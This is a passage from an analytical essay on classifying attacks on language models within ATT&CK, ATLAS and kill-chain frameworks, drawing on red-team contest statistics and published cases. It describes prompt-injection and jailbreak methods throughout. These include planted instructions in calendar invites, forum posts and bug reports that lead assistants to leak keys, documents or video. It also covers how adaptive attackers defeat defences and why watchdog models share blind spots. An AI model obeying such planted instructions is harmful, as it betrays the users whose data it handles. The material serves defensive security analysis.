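The simple formula therefore overstates the risk for some of the ways a company might use a model. This is of little help to a defender who doesn't know which scenarios are weak. A scenario that survives 200 attempts may still be vulnerable. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the defender can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly $3/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 attempts.

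Willison (2026) drew a similar lesson from an email assistant that ran on Opus 4.6 with standing rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in emails. It withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison thought this suggested that the labs' training was making injection much harder, but still advised against using such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. By the $3/n$ rule, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000. That limit applies only to attempts like these, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

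### One contest, several success rates

A success rate also depends on what the tester counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They tried to get the models to leak private data, take forbidden actions, produce banned content or adopt goals that broke their safety guidelines.

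| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | about 3.4% (over 62,000 of 1.8 million) |
| Successes as a share of user sessions, which could include several attempts | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours that contestants eventually got from every model | 100% |

All three figures are correct. A company that wants to know how many of the attacks on its system will succeed might use the first, while one that can't tolerate a single breach should use the third. The session figure also combines methods with very different success rates. Contestants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat window and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material from other sources.

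The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models were close to 100%. These rates are much higher than the contest's because the selection excluded failed drafts. They are a better guide than the contest's rates to what happens once a working attack is in circulation, but a worse guide to how hard it is to find one.

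In a later contest, attacks succeeded against every model, but at very different rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models would read, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on models from several families.

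### How the attacker changes the rate

The quality of the attacker can matter more than the choice of model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but the defences' developers had mostly tested against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs that ignored the defence.

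Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that adapted. An automated attacker generated a text, scored the result and used that score to improve its next attempt. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best on each defence, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

Most of the defences failed against the adaptive attacks. Two of them relied on prompts meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request, and their attack success rates rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attacks to over 95% with the adaptive ones. For a defence that trained the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Even against the strongest of four filters that screen text for attacks, the attacker succeeded 71% of the time.

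These results assume a very well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power, and when attacking the filters they let their program see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. They wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how much effort it would take. They also said filters remain useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a company that relied on the original papers would have believed its risk was close to zero.

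On a selected subset of the tests in 2025, the human contestants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People seem to have lost that advantage. OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. The two human scores may not be comparable, because the 2025 figure pooled the efforts of many people. Automated attackers make it easy to repeat attempts, which matters a great deal if a defence mainly increases the number of attempts needed.

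Anthropic's September tests show what a better attacker can do to a single model. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the earlier version, again with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models allowed to reason before answering and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. Probes are extra safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

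| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% with the earlier attacker to over 90% with the stronger one, though the model and scenarios stayed the same. Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but considerably less safe against the stronger one.

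The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. Anthropic rightly points out that these conditions favour the attacker, who trained on the test scenarios and could fail as often as necessary. Real attackers usually don't know the system's details, and repeated failures may expose them.

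A success rate can also be attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger Shade's successes against "Fable 5.1" came from Opus 4.8's replies. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without following a planted instruction. A database that listed the 56.87% under Fable 5.1 would therefore be recording a weakness of Opus 4.8.

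The success rate against one model also varies by task. Single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in the screen-based system, but VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. The same model also withstood 6,000 attempts as Willison's email assistant.

### Progress without immunity

Defences can still lower the rate at which attacks succeed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injection attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attacker's success rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries, rather than about 18, for an even chance of at least one success.

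The improvement may be smaller against an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to run this test. OpenAI's jailbreak tests were better in this respect because they used attackers kept out of the training. OpenAI also reported the jailbreak results by the number of attempts an attacker was allowed. With $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$, so the score accounts for an attacker's persistence.

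Improvements also reach only some models. GPT-6 Sol, which is in the same family as Astra, has a lower score than Astra (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both scores come from the same test, indirect injections are about 14 times as likely to work on Sol as on Astra.

Anthropic's card compares models across developers using 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan picked from its contests because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. These figures are probably too low for a determined attacker, because the attacks were not tailored to the models in the comparison. But they show that two companies exposed to the same technique can face very different risks.

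The evidence therefore supports the factual part of the objection. Attacks on models succeed at a rate that depends on the attacker, the model, the task and the number of attempts, and defences lower that rate without bringing it to zero. It is less clear that this counts against the matrix.

### Phishing has no patch either

Defenders of the matrix reply that ATT&CK has always included many techniques like this. A forged invoice fools only some clerks, and an attacker who guesses passwords fails almost every time but needs to succeed only once. ATT&CK lists both methods without a success rate, and hardly anyone considers the entries defective for that reason. If lacking a success rate or a patch disqualified a technique, ATT&CK would lose some of its most useful entries along with the new ones on AI.

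ATT&CK includes attacks whether or not they can be patched. Its technique for exploiting internet-facing applications covers flaws that programmers can fix completely, such as SQL injection. The same table includes phishing, which nobody can patch.

Many companies measure phishing by sending their staff harmless fake emails and counting how many people click. They don't expect to find the click rate in ATT&CK, because it depends on their staff, their training and the quality of the forgery. They can use the matrix to decide what to test, then measure the rate themselves. There is no obvious reason why prompt injection should work differently.

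This is a good reply, but the comparison with phishing and passwords is weaker in some respects than defenders suggest. A company can limit password guessing by counting failures. A thief with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance of success before the account locks, and a second login factor makes even a correct guess insufficient. Failed injections are harder to count because an assistant that ignores a planted instruction usually just summarises the email as its owner asked, and the summary may show no sign of the attack.

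The comparison with phishing has a different weakness, which is that a thousand companies may use the same model. Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. Some agents will probably escape because their settings and other data differ, but their failures will still be much more alike than those of a thousand clerks. The attacker can also practise on the same model in private until the email works, whereas a phisher can't rehearse on a copy of a clerk.

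The matrix can represent this difference reasonably well. An attack that fails 500 times in private before succeeding once in public is awkward to describe with a single rate, but an analyst can record the private attempts under the ATLAS tactic AI Attack Staging and the final email as an injection.

### Which weaknesses get CVE numbers

The objection is stronger against lists of flaws than against tactic matrices. People mainly use a CVE number to check whether they have an affected version of a product and to install the fix. This works only if they can tell one flaw from another and know when the maker has fixed each one.

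Both are difficult with a model. The contestants in 2025 found more than 62,000 attacks that worked. These might be 62,000 flaws, a few dozen strategies, or a single flaw, which is that language models follow instructions they should ignore. Counting every attack separately would swamp the list, while counting a single flaw would produce one entry that applies to nearly every language model on the market and that no maker could ever close. It's equally hard to say what would count as a fix. If retraining reduces the success rate of a particular text from 50% to 1%, the maker has greatly improved the product, but the text still works about once in a hundred tries.

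*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explores this problem in a thought experiment that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in learning algorithms and trained models, and follows such a flaw from discovery to response. Academic researchers knew a great deal about the weaknesses of machine learning but had no clear way to tell the people who ran the systems, and the paper suggests that a CVE number might provide one.

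That benefit doesn't require a complete fix, so the case for numbering model weaknesses is stronger than the patching problem suggests. An operator who learns of a weakness that can't be fixed can still restrict the model or stop using it. But ATT&CK and ATLAS already offer a shared, numbered vocabulary without implying that someone will fix each entry.

The CVE list has occasionally included weaknesses that are not conventional software bugs. CVE-2019-20634 describes a weakness in the learned model behind Proofpoint's email filter. The filter put its scores in email headers, so an attacker could collect them, train a copy of the model and use the copy to write messages that the real filter would rate favourably. But this weakness also belongs to a named product, and Proofpoint could make the attack harder by hiding the scores.

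EchoLeak, which Cross cites as an example of indirect injection, fits the same pattern, since its CVE number belongs to Microsoft 365 Copilot and not to the language model inside it. A product's maker can close the route such an attack uses to get data out, even if the model would still follow planted instructions. CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw, likewise concerns a product built around a model.

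In current practice, a weakness that involves a model can receive a CVE number, which is most useful when the maker of a specific product can change something. Models' general susceptibility to injection fits badly into a list of flaws and more easily into a list of attacker behaviour, where defenders of the matrix say it belongs.

Some critics want numbers instead of categories. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain that ATLAS gives only partial visibility into AI threats and that fixed risk scores are very poorly suited to systems whose behaviour varies. The second complaint is fair against databases that give each flaw a single severity score, but ATLAS doesn't assign such scores. Entries in other databases can include measurements. For example, a report by AVID (2026), a database of AI failures, says that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 tests of one kind of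 injection.

### What a technique entry leaves out

The comparison with phishing doesn't fully answer the objection, because an ATLAS technique entry doesn't include an attack's success rate, the number of attempts it took, or the version of the model it targeted. The maturity label, which grades only the evidence for a technique, can't replace this information.

Phishing entries can omit such details because a click rate depends mostly on one company's staff. A model's resistance to injection depends partly on the model itself, which thousands of companies use, so all of them can learn something from a careful measurement by Gray Swan. A company choosing between two email assistants would like to know that prompt injection succeeds 50 times as often against one of the underlying models as against the other, but a coverage map based on ATLAS shows the same prompt injection cell for both assistants.

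A success rate makes sense only as part of a record of a particular test or incident, so in ATT&CK's terms it belongs with the procedure, not the technique. If MITRE added a rate to each technique, it would have to choose between 2.68% and 90.93% for prompt injection against Opus 5 alone, and either number would be out of date once Gray Swan improved its attacker or Anthropic replaced the model. An average over many models and attackers would be worse, since it would describe none of them. ATLAS could instead put the rate in a case study, together with the model version and the number of attempts.

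The number of attempts has a stronger case for inclusion in the matrix, because it affects what defenders should look for. ATT&CK already accounts for it in two sub-techniques of Brute Force. Password Guessing covers an attacker who makes many guesses, and Password Spraying covers one who tries a few common passwords on many accounts. An analyst would look for many failed logins on one account for Password Guessing, but would search across the whole company for Password Spraying.

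Attacks on models vary in the same way. One attacker may send 200 versions of an email to a single assistant, leaving failed attempts that the company could find in its own logs. Another may perfect one email in private and send it to a thousand assistants. Each company may then see only a single odd message, and the victims would have to compare records to see the pattern. Both attacks would get the same code in ATLAS, because its variants of prompt injection differ only in how the instructions arrive or what triggers them.

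## The objection that an attack on a model is a single step

Critics of the matrix say that an attack on a model may take only one step, in which case columns designed for long intrusions suggest a series of events that never happened. Network intrusions usually take several steps, which gives defenders several chances to stop them. Those chances make an attack that nobody can patch easier to manage.

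### Why defenders count stages

The kill chain began as a complaint about waiting too long. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, wrote that companies usually responded to an intrusion only after it had succeeded, and assumed that a fixable flaw had let the attacker in. This did not work against well-funded spies, who kept arriving with flaws that no one had patched. The three authors, who worked at Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven stages instead:

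1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker chooses targets and researches them.
2. *Weaponization*: the attacker packs malicious code into a file, such as a PDF.
3. *Delivery*: the attacker sends the file, often by email.
4. *Exploitation*: the code runs on the victim's computer, usually through a software flaw.
5. *Installation*: the code installs a backdoor so that the attacker can return.
6. *Command and control*: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server for orders.
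7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker steals data or does whatever else they came to do.

The attacker has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The paper pairs the stages with defensive measures. For instance, an alert user may spot the email at delivery, a patch may prevent exploitation, and a firewall may block the backdoor's call to its server.

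Three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009 show how this works. The first two, sent on consecutive days, carried PDFs that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The third came almost three weeks later and looked unrelated, with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft did not know about and would not patch until May. But the attacker had sent it from the same internet address as the second email and included the same backdoor. The company's analysts had recorded both details, so they stopped the email at delivery even though they had no defence against the new exploit.

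Defenders can also catch an attack at a later stage after missing it at an earlier one. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intruder who got into the company's network in 2011 with valid credentials. A login check could do little to stop this, but the security team investigated because the intruder then behaved oddly. The team's director admitted that they had almost missed the intrusion.

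Both stories come from the company that invented the kill chain, which had a strong incentive to choose its successes. They illustrate why counting stages can work, but not how often it does.

### Three checks that share one judgement

Suppose a defender has three checks, each of which catches half of all attacks, and getting past one check has no bearing on getting past the others. The share of attacks that gets through all three is

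$$(1-0.5)^3 = 12.5\%$$

With a single check, 50% get through.

Now suppose the three checks protect a chatbot. One copy of the model checks each message for forbidden requests, a second copy, trained to refuse such requests, writes the reply, and a third checks the reply before the user sees it. If a message disguises a forbidden request as homework and the model treats it as homework, all three copies may let it through for the same reason, even though a diagram would show them as three stages.

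Let $m$ be the chance that a particular attack fools the model at any one check. If half of all attacks are well disguised and fool it 95% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and fool it 5% of the time, each check on its own still catches half of all attacks. But the share that gets past all three is

$$\frac{0.95^3+0.05^3}{2} \approx 43\%$$

| Defence | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
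| One check | 50% |
| Three independent checks | 12.5% |
| Three checks by the same model, with attacks that fool it 95% or 5% of the time | 43% |
| Three checks by the same model, with attacks that fool it always or never | 50% |
| One check by the model and one independent check | 25% |

The second and third copies of the model together stop only another 7% of all attacks, while a single independent check would stop another 25%. Ordinary code that limits what the system can do comes closest to an independent check, because its limits don't depend on how persuasive a message is.

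Real checks probably fall between these cases. The copy that checks the reply reads different text, and a reply may look suspicious even if the request did not. A model from another developer may also miss different attacks, though some strategies in the 2026 injection contest worked on several model families. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes watchdog models, which supervise another model, as a "soft" control that is interesting as an extra layer but not good enough to be the main defence.

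How much an extra check helps also varies by model. In Anthropic's September tests, adding probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by 80% against Claude Opus 5 but by only 19% against Claude Sonnet 5. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from shared blind spots, but they are a reason not to assume that a second check always halves the risk.

### Delivery, exploitation and effect in one message

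Some attacks on models seem to have too few steps for a series of independent checks. When someone types a jailbreak into a chatbot, the forbidden text appears a few seconds later. Delivery, exploitation and effect all happen in one exchange. The attacker installs nothing, needs no server, and takes no further steps that a defender might notice.

An attack that uses an altered image can take even fewer steps. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that a person still recognises it but a classifier gets it wrong. MITRE lists this kind of attack, Evade AI Model, under three ATLAS tactics: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. If a thief opens a face-recognition lock by holding up an altered photograph, an analyst could defend all three labels for that single action.

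*The AI Kill Chain*, by the vendor Pillar Security, argues that an attacker can combine reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery in one piece of content and trigger exploitation as soon as a model reads it. It therefore reduces Lockheed Martin's seven stages to four steps: untrusted content reaches the model, the model acts on it, a cascade of tool calls follows, and harm results.

The objection is convincing for weaponization and delivery, since writing a message and sending it can be nearly the same act. It is less convincing for reconnaissance, because an attacker who wants to plant instructions for an assistant first has to find out what the assistant reads, which is a separate step.

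Pillar Security's own example also has more stages than the word "collapse" suggests. A developer asks a coding assistant to open a bug report, which contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads a file of secret keys on the developer's computer, encodes the keys and sends them to a domain that the attacker controls. The attacker acts only once, but the assistant has to take several more steps, which gives the defender more than one chance to stop the attack. Ordinary code could block the assistant from reading the secrets file or from contacting an unknown domain. Pillar Security also labels the assistant's actions with ATT&CK and ATLAS codes, so it evidently still finds the vocabulary useful.

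### NVIDIA's redrawn chain

The chip maker NVIDIA kept the idea of ordered stages and changed the stages. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has five:

- *Recon*: the attacker learns what the system reads and what it can do.
- *Poison*: the attacker puts malicious input where the model will find it.
- *Hijack*: the model reads the input and starts to serve the attacker.
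- *Persist*: the input stays in a memory or database and works again later.
- *Impact*: the model's output causes harm, for instance by making a payment or leaking data.

A sixth element, iterate/pivot, is a loop in which an attacker uses a hijacked agent to rewrite its goals or poison further data.

NVIDIA describes an attack on an assistant that uses a document database to answer questions. The attacker discovers that the database also collects posts from a public forum, and publishes a post with hidden instructions. When another user later asks about a related topic, the assistant retrieves the post along with private documents and follows the instructions to encode those documents in a web link. The user's browser loads the link and sends the data to the attacker. The attacker gets persistence without extra effort because the post stays in the database.

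The company could add several independent checks to this sequence. It could strip hidden characters from forum posts before storing them. It could process public posts and private documents separately, so that a hijacked model would have nothing private to leak. It could also remove web addresses from replies, or configure the web page so that browsers refuse to contact unknown sites. None of these checks relies on the model recognising an attack, so fooling the model would not by itself defeat them.

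The chain is much less helpful for a jailbreak typed into a chatbot. NVIDIA accepts that a single hijack may be the end of the attack on a simple application, and that the impact of a direct injection usually stays within the attacker's own session. Poison, hijack and impact then all describe the same exchange, and redrawing the chain can't split it into separate steps. Redrawing does help with agents and shared databases, where planted text can travel beyond the exchange that introduced it.

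### One message in sixteen columns

A deliberately small case allows a column-by-column test of the matrix. A person with a free account sends a public chatbot one message, which wraps a forbidden request in a short story. The chatbot has no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. It writes the forbidden text, and the person reads it and closes the window. The person did no research and did not try the message on another model first.

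The table follows the column order in MITRE's 2026.07 data file.

| ATLAS column | What an analyst could record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Nothing | Empty |
| Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting: the person writes the message | Real action |
| Initial Access | The person opens the chatbot's public website | Restates access |
| AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service: the person uses the chatbot | Restates access |
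| Execution | Direct LLM Prompt Injection: the person sends the message | Real action |
| Persistence | Nothing | Empty |
| Privilege Escalation | Nothing, because the chatbot has no tools to unlock | Empty |
| Defense Evasion | LLM Jailbreak: the message gets past the model's training to refuse | Real action, the same one as under Execution |
| Credential Access | Nothing | Empty |
| Discovery | Nothing | Empty |
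| Lateral Movement | Nothing | Empty |
| Collection | Nothing | Empty |
| AI Attack Staging | Nothing, because the person did not rehearse | Empty |
| Command and Control | Nothing | Empty |
| Exfiltration | Nothing, because the reply contains no stolen data | Empty |
| Impact | Nothing, unless the person uses the text to harm someone | Empty |

Eleven of the 16 columns are empty. Another two record only that the attacker could use a public website, which is equally true of an ordinary customer. An analyst would learn more from these two columns if the access were unusual, for example if the attacker had obtained the model's internal parameters.

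The remaining three columns describe only two acts, writing the message and sending it. Sending it appears under both Execution and Defense Evasion but fits neither well. ATLAS defines Execution as running malicious code, and no code ran. It defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, though its jailbreak entry extends this to evading a model's own guidelines. An analyst who used the narrower definition of prompt injection, which applies only when there are operator or user instructions to override, would leave the Execution column empty too.

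The blank under Impact is more awkward than the others. The person wanted the forbidden text and got it, so the attack succeeded, but ATLAS reserves Impact for damage to AI systems and data or for harm outside them. The table therefore looks the same as it would if the chatbot had received the message and refused, except for the jailbreak entry. (Whether a provider should treat this success as a security incident at all is a separate dispute.)

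A chatbot's defenders would learn more from the text of the jailbreak entry than from its position in the matrix. The entry describes nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction and encoding, but none has its own identifier. One strategy is to begin with harmless requests and push a little further with each message. A defender could interrupt this sequence halfway, but every message in it would get the same identifier, even though the columns divide a single message into several entries.

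### Tactics as goals without an order

Defenders of the matrix can reply that it was never meant to show a sequence. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which describes the framework's design, treats tactics as "tags", so a technique can have several. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states more directly that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion.

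On this reading, neither the 11 blanks nor the use of two labels for one message is a defect. The theft of the clerk's password and the company's contracts took an evening and filled only three columns of ATT&CK. The labels record purposes, and a single act, such as keylogging, can serve more than one.

The ATLAS file supports this reply, because its numbering of tactics does not show the order of events in an attack. The file links the matrix to each tactic through a relationship called "sequences" and gives each tactic a numbered position, but AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack, is in position 13, while Execution is in position 5. MITRE offers a separate tool, Attack Flow, for recording what happened in what order. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describes version 4 of Attack Flow as a way to turn the evidence from an incident into connected flows.

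The reply refutes the charge that the matrix imposes a false order on attacks, but it does not show that the columns are useful for an attack that consists of one message. Strom and colleagues suggest a fair way to judge this when they explain why ATT&CK has separate columns for Collection and Exfiltration. The two were originally one tactic, because stealing data looked like a single action. MITRE split them because gathering data and removing it have different motives, can happen at different times, and give defenders different places to look.

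The jailbreak in the example fails all three parts of this test. Its Execution and Defense Evasion entries have the same motive, happen at the same moment, and would appear in the same line of the chatbot's log. By MITRE's reasoning for adding a new column, one column would be enough for both. The reply therefore supports the matrix as a format, but accepts that its columns add little to a description of one-message attacks.

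Even when a jailbreak is a single step, its entry is useful because it gives the attack a shared identifier and links it to countermeasures, though a plain list could do that too. The columns become useful when the same jailbreak begins a longer attack. ATLAS also lists LLM Jailbreak under Privilege Escalation, for attackers who want to use an agent's tools, and an analyst who sees that label knows to check what the agent did next.

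MITRE could also change the columns. Strom and colleagues expected that new kinds of technology might need new tactics, and MITRE added the Impact tactic to ATT&CK in 2019 because the older columns could not describe attacks meant to destroy or disrupt. A new ATLAS tactic for obtaining forbidden output would at least record what the person in the example was trying to do.

### Preparation that the defender cannot see

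The one-message jailbreak example leaves out preparation. People who want a particular answer from a chatbot often read about jailbreaks that worked for others, write several drafts and test them. ATLAS has entries for this kind of work. Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis covers reading about known weaknesses, Create Proxy AI Model covers obtaining a stand-in for the target, and Verify Attack covers checking that an attack works before using it. If the person had done all three, the message would be the last of several steps, and Reconnaissance and AI Attack Staging would no longer be empty.

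These extra stages help a defender only if the defender can observe them. As MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* acknowledges, attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. The Verify Attack entry warns that testing may be hard to detect because it can take very few queries, or none at all if the attacker has a copy of the model. In the arithmetic of several checks, a stage that the defender can't see is a check that catches nothing. If an attack has three stages but the defender can see only the last, and catches half of the attacks there, the result is the same as with one check:

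$$(1-0)\,(1-0)\,(1-0.5) = 50\%$$

The true figure may be worse, because a check that catches half of all untested messages will probably catch fewer of those an attacker has already tried on a copy of the same model. The extra stage would then help only the attacker.

Attacks on conventional systems also involve preparation that defenders can't see. Lockheed Martin could not watch its attackers pack malicious code into PDFs, so its analysts worked backwards from what arrived. The malicious files from the first two emails each contained a harmless document to show the user, an exact copy of one on an aerospace institute's website. The attackers had evidently collected material there. All three emails also used the same simple encryption method, which linked them. A year after the kill chain paper, MITRE (2012) likewise advised defenders to study weaponization through the artefacts it leaves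 behind.

A jailbreak also leaves an artefact, its own text, and a provider can search its logs for the wording of published jailbreaks. But the kill chain depends on attackers reusing tools and infrastructure, which Hutchins and colleagues argued they have to do to keep their costs down. The third email failed because its sender had reused an address and a backdoor. Rewording a paragraph takes much less work than writing a new backdoor, especially if a language model does the rewording. Still, a jailbreak that works in one phrasing may fail in another, so some recognisable features may survive from one version to the next.

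How much of an attacker's preparation others can see also depends on where it happens. If the attacker tests draft prompts on the target chatbot, its logs record the refusals, and the provider can look for accounts that keep rephrasing the same forbidden request. Neither the provider nor its customers can see tests run on a downloaded model.

The third possibility is to practise on the same commercial model that the target uses. MITRE warns that an attacker may find a jailbreak through the model provider's service and then use it against another company's product. The provider may have a record of every failed attempt, but the company under attack receives only the version that works. To stop the attack at the earlier stage, that company would need the provider to notice the attempts and either block the account or pass on a warning.

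## How many stages recorded attacks on AI applications have

A jailbreak typed into a chatbot may take only one message, but many products now connect a model to an inbox, a memory or a set of tools, and an attack on such a product can last much longer. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that these longer attacks now resemble malware campaigns, and they call the malicious text *promptware*. A second version of the paper, released a month later with Elad Feldman as a fourth author, lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which of seven stages each attack went through.

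Most of the 36 recorded attacks have at least four stages, which seems to refute the objection that an attack on a model is a single step. The strength of this evidence depends on what was counted as a stage.

### The seven stages

1. *Initial access*: the malicious instructions enter the text that the model reads.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the instructions get the model to do something it would normally refuse. The authors count jailbreaks here.
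3. *Reconnaissance*: the instructions get the model to reveal which data, tools and services it can reach.
4. *Persistence*: the instructions stay somewhere from which the model may read them again.
5. *Command and control*: the model keeps fetching new instructions from a source that the attacker controls.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other users, devices or applications.
7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a payment.

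*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) describes an attack on Google's assistant that went through five of these stages. The researchers sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title. The instructions told it to wait for an ordinary word such as "thanks" and then open a Zoom call, which streamed video of the victim.

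The authors code the invitation as initial access and talking the assistant into a new role as privilege escalation. They code the entry's place in the calendar as persistence, the move from the calendar to Zoom as lateral movement, and the video as the objective. The attack had no reconnaissance stage and no command and control stage.

### The 36 cases

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
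|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

No case has six or seven stages. Twenty-two cases, or 61%, have four or more. (The paper's abstract puts this at "at least" 21, one fewer than its own table.)

Nassi and colleagues conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to four or more. Most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, but 2023 has only three cases. The share of cases with four or more stages then rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% afterward, though adding one stage to two of the three-stage cases from 2024 would reverse the trend. Persistence barely changed, appearing in 6 of the 12 cases from 2024 and 12 of the 21 later ones. Lateral movement rose from 3 of 12 to 8 of 21.

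The paper gives no rule for choosing the cases, and many of them are demonstrations by researchers. A researcher gets little credit for repeating a short attack that others have already published, so published attacks may get longer even if criminals' attacks do not. One person's interests can also affect the trend. The security researcher Johann Rehberger alone reported about a dozen of the attacks the paper cites. Nassi helped create both of the paper's main examples, the calendar attack and an email worm.

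The records could also be biased in the other direction, because a researcher who has shown that an assistant will leak one secret can stop there and report the flaw, while a thief would carry on.

The thefts that the paper describes don't settle how many stages attacks on AI applications have. In November 2024, someone took about $47,000 in cryptocurrency from Freysa, an AI agent built to guard a prize, on the 482nd attempt. The count of stages leaves out the 481 failed attempts before it. In early 2025, a thief used a conventional intrusion to get into the dashboard of AiXBT, a trading agent, and queued commands there that moved about $105,000 out of a wallet the agent ran.

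Attacks probably gained stages partly because the products changed. The early targets were mostly chatbots, while later ones included phone assistants and coding tools that can run programs. An attacker's instructions can't persist in a chatbot that forgets each conversation, and they can't spread from one that isn't connected to anything else.

### Why one message can have three stages

Under the paper's definitions, even the simplest jailbreak has three stages, all within one exchange. The message reaches the model (initial access), gets past its training to refuse (privilege escalation), and produces the forbidden text, which the paper lists among the outcomes of early attacks (actions on objective).

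A count of three is therefore compatible with the single-step objection, and 14 of the 36 cases have three stages or fewer. The other 22 are better evidence against the objection, because an attack with four or more stages must include at least one of reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, or lateral movement.

The coding of these cases is not always convincing, though. Damianakis and Psounis compared the paper's labels with their own classification of injection techniques. Some labels under privilege escalation did not describe a way of overcoming a refusal. "Zero-click RAG" and "auto RAG mix" describe the channel through which the text arrived. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a store of documents and giving the results to the model.) "Approval bypass" describes what the attack was aimed at. If a case's privilege escalation entry only describes how the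 text got in, the paper counts the text's arrival twice.

The two versions of the paper also differ. The first had five stages, leaving out reconnaissance and treating command and control as a form of persistence. Agentic ProbLLMs, an attack that used a web page to take over Claude's computer-use tool, has an entry at all five stages in the first version but at only four in the second, even though the second lists more stages. The calendar attack has five in both, but its privilege escalation is the delayed trigger in the first version and the new role in the second.

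Changes like these are normal in a new framework. However, the paper doesn't mention a second person classifying the cases independently, so we can't tell how often another analyst would have reached the same totals.

The first version warns that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and it calls the chain a tool for structured thinking. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks the malicious text into its working parts, treats the stages even more loosely. One part can serve several stages, a stage can involve several parts, and the stages are optional and need not run in order. This flexibility does little harm when an analyst uses the chain to think through an attack, but it makes the totals hard to interpret.

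### Morris II, an email that copies itself

Morris II is a worm that researchers built in 2024 to spread between email assistants. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions. The victim's mail system stores the email and makes it searchable.
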